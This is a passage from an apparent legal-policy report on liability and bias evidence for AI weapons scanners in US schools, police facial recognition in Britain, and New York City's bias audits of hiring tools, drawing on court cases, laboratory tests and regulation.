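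*States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that five of the 65 districts offered the chance to cancel accepted. The rest may have been satisfied or had no money for a replacement. But each had now received notice that the FTC considered some of Evolv's claims misleading. If someone at one of those schools is injured with a knife that a scanner missed, the district will struggle to argue that it had no reason to check.

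### How the SAFETY Act works

Evolv's scanners also have a federal designation that can determine who pays after an attack. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep anti-terrorism technology off the market. The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security grant two kinds of approval.

The first is *designation*. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the Secretary considers whether the technology is useful and effective, but also how large the seller's potential liability is and whether anyone would deploy the product without protection. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) adds that a product need not satisfy every criterion. A buyer therefore can't infer from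 a designation how well a scanner detects knives. The buyer also can't easily look up the evidence, because the department treats the whole application as confidential.

A designated seller must carry liability insurance in an amount the department approves, and that amount caps what it can owe. Courts may not award punitive damages, and they subtract from the award whatever victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

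The second approval, *certification*, requires a closer review of whether the product will perform as intended and is safe. Courts must then presume that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which defeats claims over a defective design or a missing warning. Only evidence that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its submission to the department can rebut this presumption, so evidence that the product failed is not enough.

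After an act of terrorism, injured people have a single federal claim over the technology's performance. In the department's view, they can bring it only against the seller, not buyers or users, so buyers are immune without applying for anything. The department reasons that victims would otherwise sue a customer, the customer would sue the seller, and the seller would indirectly lose its protection.

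The statute is less clear than the department's summary. It allows the claim only for injuries "proximately caused by sellers", which fits the department's reading. But another provision requires the seller's insurance to protect customers "to the extent of their potential liability", which is odd if customers have no liability. The department deals with this by not requiring sellers to buy such cover, but a court might disagree with its reading.

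The immunity also depends little on how anyone uses the product. The department generally attaches no conditions to its approvals, and under its rules a user's changes after the sale can't end the protection. A school that lowered a scanner's sensitivity to shorten the morning queue could therefore argue that it was still immune. The wage rules in the first section are much stricter, because an employer loses its defence if the facts differ from those in the official letter. Lawyers still see some risk for users of approved products. Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026) note in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* that airports and other users often seek their own designation to cover gaps in how they operate a product or combine it with others.

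The cap matters most in the largest attacks. Suppose 50 people each suffer losses of $2 million, and the scanner's seller has $25 million of insurance. Even if the seller is fully at fault, the victims recover only a quarter of their $100 million in losses from it. Under the department's reading, they recover nothing from the venue that ran the scanner. If the department has also certified the scanner, they may recover nothing from the seller either. Shipping law avoided this result by excusing the surveyor while keeping the shipowner liable.

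### Would a school shooting count?

All of this protection applies only if an "act of terrorism" has occurred. Under the statute, the act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (with some exceptions for ships and aircraft), and use weapons or methods "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss". The Secretary must also determine that it meets these requirements. The definition does not mention politics or ideology.

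Almost any school shooting meets the first two requirements. Whether it meets the third depends on which words "mass" modifies. If it modifies only "destruction", any weapon meant to injure somebody is enough, and the stabbing in Utica was terrorism, which Congress can hardly have meant. If it also modifies "injury", an attempt to kill dozens of students could qualify, but one student's attack on another could not.

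In practice, the Secretary's determination has been the larger obstacle. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a music festival. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had hired a security contractor whose services the department had certified. In 2018 MGM sued victims, asking judges to declare that the Act protected it. Like a school with a designated scanner, MGM had bought an approved service, and it wanted the buyer's immunity. In the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, a SAFETY Act lawyer said that MGM was "drawing far too broad of a circle".

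MGM argued that a judge could decide whether the shooting was terrorism. The department answered that only the Secretary could, and that the Secretary had not done so, according to The Nevada Independent. In July 2018 the law firm Venable noted that no mass shooting had received the designation. No court resolved the question, because MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million and then dropped its cases, as JD Supra reports. Since the deadliest of these shootings did not bring a determination, a school district is unlikely to get one after a less deadly shooting, and even less likely after a stabbing.

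So the Act would almost certainly not have protected the Utica district, and ordinary negligence law applies to it. But a school could easily misunderstand what the designation means. Evolv's chief executive told investors in 2022 that the designation and the NCS4 results together gave "further validation" of the company's technology. In June 2026 Evolv announced that the department had designated its second product, eXpedite, which uses AI to search X-ray images of bags without a trained operator. The announcement lists school districts among the users and says that the Act concerns terrorism and "may" provide protection. But a purchasing manager who sees only a federal designation on a list of awards could mistake it for a test result.

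### The cameras at Antioch High School

A lawsuit in Nashville concerns a different technology and involves no certificate. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that looks for visible guns in school security camera footage. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded two others and killed himself. The software raised no alarm before the shooting.

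Antonyous Henin, one of the wounded, sued on 1 May 2026. The defendants are Omnilert and System Integrations, the firm that installed the software, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. The school district is not a defendant. Henin's lawyers say that Omnilert promised to detect guns "before a shot is fired". They allege that it knew or should have known that its system had serious limits. The complaint, as quoted by Ars Technica, lists these as the placement and angle of the cameras, the lighting, and how close and visible the weapon is. It accuses Omnilert of failing to warn about these limits and System Integrations of setting up and testing the system carelessly.

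In WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria. It said that camera pointed at a different part of the room and the gun apparently stayed hidden until the attack. Omnilert believed the software had worked, because it raised an alarm when police officers later drew their guns in front of the same camera. The district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras.

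The two explanations would have different legal consequences. If the gunman was in view but too far away, the important fact is the distance at which the software stops recognising a handgun, which Omnilert was in the best position to know. If no camera with the software was pointing at him, the important fact is where the district chose to install the software. The district knew that best, although it may not have understood what the choice meant. In its main defence, Omnilert is therefore blaming the district, which Henin has not sued.

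The district's absence from the lawsuit doesn't show that Henin's lawyers thought it had been careful. American public bodies often have some immunity from negligence claims, and it is easier to persuade a jury to blame a company that promised to save lives. The lawyers also point out that Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting. But Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) explains that courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove fault, because that would discourage companies from making them.

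### What a school could have found out

Before the stabbing, a district considering Evolv's scanner could not have read the 53% figure in the press, since IPVM published it afterwards. But it could have noticed from the public report that NCS4 specialises in sports venues, where few people carry a laptop, and that nobody had tested large items. It could also have seen that NCS4 had blacked out much of the section on weapons, the part a school needs most. A careful buyer would have asked Evolv for the private version. If Evolv had refused, or provided a misleading version, the district would have had a much better excuse than if it had never asked.

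The district could also have run its own test in about an hour. Suppose a police officer carries five different knives through the scanner, one at a time, after the students have gone home. If the scanner has a 53% chance of detecting each knife, the chance that it detects all five is 0.53⁵, or about 4%. The test would therefore very probably have disproved the claim that Express detects all weapons. Missed pistols are harder to find because the scanner detects 92% of them, so the officer would need 36 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Like the small hospital's test of a sepsis model, this test would reliably expose only large failures.

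Daily use can't replace such a test. NBC 5 Chicago obtained figures from a district in Rockford, Illinois, where the scanners had found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms over laptops. Such records can show which weapons a scanner caught and which students it stopped needlessly, but not how many knives it missed. A school may therefore keep thinking that its scanner works until someone is injured with a knife it missed.

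At Antioch, staff could have held a replica gun in each corner of the empty cafeteria and noted where the alarm failed. This would have revealed both a camera pointing the wrong way and a limit on distance. But many districts would not know to run this test unless the developer told them that distance and angle mattered, which is why the claim about missing warnings is strong. A school that has been told the limits can check for them more easily, and would have more trouble claiming later that it didn't know about them.

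A court should also consider when a district bought its scanners. Louisville's school district agreed to pay $11.7 million for Evolv scanners in 2023, after the stabbing in Utica and after IPVM had published the results, while the FTC was investigating the company. A district that bought then could still have had good reasons, such as wanting to find guns more than knives, but it could not claim to have been as badly informed as Utica.

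### Should the law shield schools?

A legislature could extend the SAFETY Act's approach to ordinary violence, so that injured students could sue the company that sold the scanner but not the school. Those who propose to shield certified AI in general face a similar choice. There are good reasons to protect schools this way. A district has little technical staff, and legal fees take money away from teaching. The seller knows more about the product and can spread the cost of testing. An $80,000 test would come to $100 for each of the 800 schools that the FTC says had Evolv's scanners. An insured company may also be better able than a small district to pay a badly injured student, and its premiums will rise if its scanners keep missing weapons.

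Supporters can add that a school afraid of liability might otherwise install no scanner. Blad reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old in March 2026 after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack. If fear of liability kept such a detector out of a school, the students would be less safe.

However, schools have not needed this encouragement. They bought Evolv's scanners in 40 states although the federal shield almost certainly does not cover the violence they were worried about. This weakens the claim that schools need a new immunity before they will buy. It does not prove that liability never deters a purchase, because some schools may have misunderstood the designation and others may already have felt protected by public bodies' immunity. Faster adoption also helps only if the new scanner is better than what the school would otherwise have used. Utica, for example,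 gave up on its AI scanners and went back to metal detectors.

The seller also can't do the school's part of the work, which is to choose the scanner's setting, train the staff and decide whether to switch the machine on. The seller can only measure how many knives the scanner finds at each setting. In March 2025 a student at a middle school in Killeen, Texas, stabbed a 14-year-old classmate to death. The victim's father sued the district and Evolv, and the company replied that its scanner was not in use that day, according to KXXV's *Father of student stabbed, killed at school sues Killeen ISD, Evolv Technologies*. KXXV's *Wrongful death lawsuit dropped against Killeen ISD, continues against Evolv Technology* reports that he later dropped his claim against the district but not the one against Evolv. Under a shield for schools, the seller would be the only defendant in every such case from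 the start, even if the school had left the scanner off.

False alarms are another reason to keep some responsibility with the school. In October 2025 armed police handcuffed a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a detection system mistook a crumpled crisp packet for a gun. A developer can reduce such mistakes, but the school decides whether somebody looks at the picture before the police arrive.

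A narrower liability shield would meet most of these objections. It could protect a school from claims over faults that only the seller could reasonably have discovered, if the school had asked for the full test results and tried the scanner on a few weapons in its own entrance. These checks would take a district a few hours. The school would remain responsible for its settings, staff and camera positions. The seller would also have a reason to disclose the scanner's limits, since the school could otherwise blame the seller for hiding them.

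Legislators may soon have to settle the point. Georgia's House has passed a bill that would require every public school to have weapon detection at its entrances, and lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island have proposed similar ones. Schools that are required to buy scanners would not need immunity as an incentive, and it would be less fair to blame them for having a scanner at all. But the Georgia bill would let schools choose ordinary metal detectors, so a district that picked an AI system would still have to explain why it thought that system would find a knife.

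## Police facial recognition in Britain

A police force can't find out whom its facial recognition cameras match by mistake as easily as a school can test a scanner by carrying knives past it, because the software deletes every face that doesn't match, to protect passers-by. South Wales Police scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018 without knowing whether its software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully by not finding out.

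### Edward Bridges and the equality duty

For live facial recognition, police first draw up a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people they are looking for, mostly from custody records. Cameras film people walking past. The software turns each face into numbers, compares it with the faces on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold, the software raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

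Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, in a busy shopping street on 21 December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. In the first deployment, the force used watchlists of 919 people. It got ten alerts, two of them wrong, and made two arrests. In the second, it got one correct match and no false alerts.

Bridges won on privacy and data protection grounds, mainly because the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. He also won under the *public sector equality duty* in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might disadvantage people of a particular race or sex, among other groups. The judges described this as a duty about process, under which a public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know.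 Bridges therefore didn't have to prove that the software was biased. The lower court had noted that there was no evidence of bias, but the appeal judges said this was "to put the cart before the horse".

The force pointed to figures from one of its officers. Of 208 false alerts over about a year, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded he had seen no bias. But he didn't know how many people of each group had walked past. If 10% of passers-by were from other groups, those people were much less likely than white north Europeans to trigger a false alert, but if only 0.5% were, they were three times as likely.

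The force also argued that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to confirm the software's match before anyone intervened. The judges replied that people misidentify faces too, and that a human check doesn't show whether the software is biased.

The remaining evidence came from a manager at a subsidiary of NEC, the software's developer. He said that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release the details, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that the force could not rule out bias without them. The judges did not decide between the two. They thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but found that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through independent verification, that the software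 was free of unacceptable bias. The force obtained the manager's statement only after Bridges sued, so it could not have relied on that statement before then.

The judges called the duty "non-delegable", the word lawyers also use for a shipowner's duty to make a ship seaworthy. A shipowner must pay damages if its expert was careless, but a police force has probably done its duty if it commissions a competent test and takes the results seriously, even if the test later proves wrong. The consequence was also milder for the force, since the court only declared that it had acted unlawfully.

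### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested a newer version of NEC's software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The researchers later compared the footage with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. Because the researchers knew who had walked past, they had the figures that the South Wales officer lacked.

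No force used a watchlist that large. The researchers used it to get enough mistakes to compare groups, since the chance of a false alert grows roughly in proportion to the size of the list. They then divided the measured rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000, close to what the Metropolitan Police had been using, and by 178 for a list of 1,000, more typical of South Wales.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist recognised | False alerts, list of 178,000 | False alerts, list of 10,000 (estimate) | Participants falsely matched: Asian / Black / White |
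|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | below 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 (NEC's default) | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

Results also depend on how strict the software is about which faces it will process. When the researchers loosened this setting for the London footage, the recognition rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%. False alerts rose to 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000 people. Police usually quote the figures from this looser setting.

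### Why a finding does not carry to a lower threshold

Lowering the alert threshold can add false alerts and correct recognitions but cannot remove any. For example, a woman who is not on the watchlist, and whose highest score against anyone on it is 0.57, triggers a false alert at a threshold of 0.56 but not at 0.60. Both rates at 0.60 are therefore minimums for the rates at 0.56 and maximums for those at 0.64. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, so it can claim fewer false alerts than the headline figure but cannot claim to recognise 89% of the people it is looking for. The closest figure from the test is 79%.

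A high threshold can also hide differences between groups. If the software tends to give Black people higher scores against strangers, nobody will notice at 0.64, where it falsely matched no one. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 participants it falsely matched were Black, although Black people made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

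Supporters and critics could both cite this result. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, emphasises that at some settings the groups do not differ significantly. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the test had confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could reduce by choosing their settings. Both descriptions fit the table on race, but the test of live recognition found no significant difference by sex.

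The reassurance at 0.60 is weaker than it sounds, though. Mansfield treated the system as fair if any difference between groups was not statistically significant, and a small test meets that standard more easily than a large one. With the less strict settings, the software falsely matched seven people at 0.60, four Asian and three Black. White people made 45% of the walks, so if everyone had been at equal risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 1.5%. This proves little alone, because anyone who looks through enough results will find some oddity like it. But Mansfield's estimates from still photographs of the same participants also suggest that the risk differed between groups. At 0.60, with a list of 10,000, he put the false match rate at roughly 1 in 4,500 for Black people and Asian men, and below 1 in 10,000 for White people and Asian women.

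### Searches of the Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime to compare a picture of an unknown person with custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make about 25,000 such searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images. The searches use software from another developer, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software with photographs of almost the same participants. In this test, a false match means that the software returned somebody when the person in the picture was not in the database.

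| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Each developer uses its own scale, so a Cognitec score of 0.80 is not necessarily stricter than an NEC score of 0.60. A force that changed software but kept the same number would not know how strict its new setting was.

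The Home Office does not give the threshold police use, but says that at this setting the software finds over 99% of true matches. That rules out 0.85 and above, so police must have used a threshold in the range where the groups differ widely. The Home Office puts this finding more mildly, saying that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which should make false matches more common at any threshold. The test used clear photographs, whereas police often search with stills from CCTV or doorbell cameras.

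The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match poses a risk to people already in the database, whom police might treat as suspects, rather than to the person in the picture.

An earlier test could easily have missed this bias. In 2023 Mansfield reported that NEC's software put the right person first in every search with a still photograph, and the police summary concluded that its performance did not vary between groups. But that result covered only searches for people in the database, with no minimum score for a match. Cognitec's software did almost as well on the same measure, putting the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A deployer that reads "no difference between groups" in a certificate should ask which kind of mistake the certifier counted.

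The Home Office bought a different algorithm, which it says police can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. Police chiefs updated their equality assessments and reissued guidance reminding staff that a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every match. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. These steps were sensible, but in the meantime police were relying on human checks, which the Court of Appeal had held were not enough to meet the equality duty. Police had also upgraded the search tool in 2021, the year after *Bridges*, but the Home Office commissioned this test only in winter 2023. A court would want to know what else police had done to check for bias between those dates.

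### The 2026 High Court ruling

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because the software had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Metropolitan Police later paid him a settlement and rewrote its policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy, arguing that it still left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

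In April 2026, two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey, rejected the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They found that the policy set clear limits, unlike the one in *Bridges*. For example, police may use the cameras at a crime hotspot only if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local area.

The ruling does not settle whether the laboratory's test satisfies the equality duty, because the claimants did not raise that duty. Holgate and Farbey recorded that nobody had referred them to the text of Mansfield's report, so they relied on a police witness's description of it, which the claimants did not dispute. They also quoted the report's false alert rates for lists of 10,000 and 1,000, although the Metropolitan Police's actual lists between September 2024 and May 2025 averaged 15,537 and never fell below 13,419.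 The expected rate for a list of average size is about 50% higher than for a list of 10,000.

The force's record in use is better evidence than that comparison suggests. From January to early September 2024 it had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, far below the rate of 1 in 6,000 expected from the test at the default settings. None of its 453 alerts in the rest of that year were false, and 12 were false from January to early October 2025. The force's higher threshold probably explains some of this. But these totals combine everyone the cameras filmed, so they can't show whether the mistakes affected some groups more than others.

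Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the court also did not consider whether the cameras were necessary, and that Thompson intends to appeal. The judges declined to "speculate" about permanent cameras, but the Metropolitan Police is already expanding their use. In a six-month trial in Croydon, it mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures, filmed over 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). It plans to install more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Parliament has not yet passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The government closed a consultation in February 2026, and the policing minister has promised new legislation, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*.

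### What the test settles and what each force must check

Mansfield's test provides most of what the judges in *Bridges* found missing. An outside body tested the software on the streets where two forces use it, and counted its mistakes by race, sex and age. Jain had wanted to see NEC's training data, which NEC never had to disclose, but a count of the software's mistakes is more direct evidence of bias than the make-up of the photographs that trained it. The Metropolitan Police sets its threshold at 0.64. A force that uses the tested version at that threshold has a good answer to the claim that it never checked the software for bias.

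A force that ran the same software at a setting of 0.56 would have a much weaker defence. It could not claim to have relied on a clean result, because the report it cited would contain evidence of bias at that setting. A force with different software could not use this report as a defence. It would be in a weaker position than employers who rely on bias audits built from other companies' data, since those audits at least cover the same product. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has begun to close this gap by testing Corsight's Apollo 4, a rival live system, with the 2022 recordings.

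Using the same recordings makes products easier to compare, but it also gives every test the same omissions. The weather was bright on all five days. The participants' photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The researchers left out people wearing face masks and did not analyse people of mixed ethnicity as a group.

The watchlist also differs between forces. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnic group, so a list made up largely of young Black men puts other young Black men at more risk of a false match. People who look like a relative on the list are also at risk. The test mostly compared participants with strangers, but it included a pair of identical twins. Their photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, above every threshold in the table, so raising the threshold to 0.64 would not reliably protect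 someone whose twin is on the list. It may not protect someone who closely resembles a brother, as Thompson does.

Where the software is used affects both kinds of mistake. It recognised 91% of participants when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day it recognised only 77% of those shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people hid them. Small differences in false alert rates also lead to actual stops when crowds are larger. Mansfield judged that with a list of 1,000, differences between groups would hardly matter even at 0.56, unless the crowd was well above 32,000. A van might film that many people in a day, but Foot (2026) reports in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the fixed cameras planned for central London will scan hundreds of thousands of faces daily. Even software that treats every group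 equally will produce more false alerts among Black people if a force mostly puts its cameras where Black people live.

Forces can check some of this with little effort. Mansfield suggested that before a deployment, police might run the participants' photographs against the watchlist they intend to use and see which groups the software falsely matches. The laboratory arranged to give the Metropolitan Police the photographs and footage for future tests. The equality duty requires reasonable steps, and a force that already has the software, the watchlist and the test photographs would struggle to explain why this check was unreasonable.

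## Hiring tools and New York City's bias audits

A British police force cannot defend itself by citing a test of software it doesn't use. American employers have faced a stricter limit since the 1970s. They may be unable to rely on a study of the exact hiring test they use if the study covered a different job.

The limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle required applicants for skilled jobs at its paper mill to pass two general ability tests. Black employees sued, arguing that the tests kept Black workers out of those jobs. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests predicted good work. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which the mill's managers carried out without him. They compared the test scores of 105 employees with their supervisors' opinions of them.

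The results were uneven, and one of the tests predicted the supervisors' opinions in only three of eight lines of work. The company still wanted to use both tests throughout. The Court said that an employer may use a test for jobs outside the study only if there are "no significant differences" between them and the jobs studied. Albemarle couldn't show this because nobody had analysed what skills any of the jobs needed.

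The U.S. Supreme Court found the study "materially defective" in other ways too. Supervisors had judged which of two workers was better without a definition of "better". Nearly all the workers in the study were white and experienced, but the mill gave the tests to new applicants, who were younger and often not white. An employer today would repeat two of Albemarle's mistakes if it bought software tested on experienced sales staff and used it to choose trainee nurses.

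### When an employer may borrow a study

Validity studies matter because of how American law treats *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an applicant must first prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, which a validity study helps it do. Sincerely trusting the supplier isn't enough, because the employer still needs evidence that the tool picks good workers. If the employer makes this showing, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

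Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), set out what evidence they would accept in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. An employer may borrow a study that compares test scores with job performance, whether another employer or the test's publisher ran it, on three conditions:

1. The study clearly demonstrates that the test is valid.
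2. Workers in the borrower's job and in the studied job perform substantially the same main tasks, according to an analysis of each job.
3. The study examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the borrower's labour market.

An employer that can't feasibly run its own fairness study may temporarily borrow a study that lacks the fairness evidence required by the third condition. The second condition always requires some work from the employer, because the publisher can't analyse a job it has never seen. Even an employer that meets all three conditions can't borrow a study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly.

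The Guidelines also list things that can never replace evidence of validity, including a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional literature, the number of employers who use it and testimonials from people who sell it. Under such a rule, a school district that had bought its weapon scanners because of Evolv's advertising would have had no acceptable evidence that they worked.

The Guidelines were apparently still in force in early December 2026, but probably not for much longer. In June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, called them unconstitutional but acknowledged that they were "still in effect today". The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November that would rescind their main provisions from January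 2027. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but there was no sign of a final rule by early December.

Other agencies have moved faster. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors, which had included the Guidelines, effective 26 October 2026.

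Rescinding the EEOC's guidelines would remove the employer's best-known way to prove that a test is valid, but applicants could still sue under Title VII, and employers would still need a defence. The Supreme Court took the "no significant differences" rule from an earlier version of the guidelines, so an employer might argue that the rule should end with them. But *Albemarle* would remain a precedent, and its reasoning doesn't depend on any agency, because a study of one job is weak evidence about another unless somebody has compared the two.

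The Justice Department's opinion would change much more than the Guidelines. It treats aptitude tests and similar procedures as "presumptively job-related", so only irrational or arbitrary ones could break the law. An employer would then have little legal reason to validate a hiring tool. The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009.

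According to Husch Blackwell's summary, former EEOC leaders replied that the Court has enforced the ban on disparate impact for decades without finding that it conflicts with the Constitution. They added that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. They have the stronger argument on the presumption, because the statute says the employer must "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind a court hearing an applicant's lawsuit.

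### What New York City's audit computes

New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to obtain an independent *bias audit* of the tools every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that the tools are in use, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

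The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios* by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30% / 50% = 0.6.

Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. New York City's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 for women and keep using the tool without breaking the city's audit rules. Rejected women could then use that ratio as part of the evidence for the first step of a lawsuit. The law doesn't protect employers with good ratios either, because it doesn't limit candidates' right to sue.

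Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or a no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 of the men and 450 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, about 122 of those 200 will be men and 78 will be women, which gives a ratio of 0.64. The published ratio is correct, but it applies to a cut-off that this employer doesn't use. An employer that relies on it makes the same mistake as a police force that quotes a false alert rate from another threshold.

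### An audit built on other employers' data

The city's rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a combined audit only if it gave the auditor records from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. An employer new to the tool can therefore start with an audit of other companies' applicants. When it needs another audit a year later, it has its own records and must contribute them. If there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must include the reason and the source of the data.

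This is a sensible compromise for a first-time buyer, which has nothing to test. It works less well for an existing customer, because the rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the auditor to report each employer's results separately. A small employer's problem can vanish in the total:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
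| All other employers in the audit | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,400 of 5,000 | 0.96 |
| Combined audit | 2,550 of 5,100 | 2,430 of 5,100 | 0.95 |

The employer in the first row has followed the rule and can publish a ratio of 0.95. It also has the records from which anyone with a spreadsheet could calculate its own ratio, 0.60, in a few minutes. If it never checked, it would have trouble persuading a court that it reasonably relied on the combined figure. A very small employer has a better excuse, since a ratio based on 20 men and 20 women could easily be 0.6 by chance.

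The Guidelines require an employer that relies on someone else's study to compare its jobs with those studied, while under New York's rule, reliance on a shared audit depends only on whether the employer contributed data. A tool might treat men and women equally when it ranks accountants but unequally when it ranks warehouse workers, perhaps because it favours people who mention sports, and a combined audit needn't report results for the two jobs separately.

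The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good workers, so a tool that picked people at random would get excellent ratios. It doesn't cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and can't assign people to a group if they didn't state their race or sex. A change to the software or to the mix of applicants (a distribution shift) can make the ratios out of date before the next audit is due.

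### How the law has worked

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool (3%).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than this. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer has complied. Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem.

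Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 has a strong incentive to decide that its recruiters don't rely on the tool very much, and to publish nothing. A company choosing software should therefore be cautious about treating the published audits as typical.

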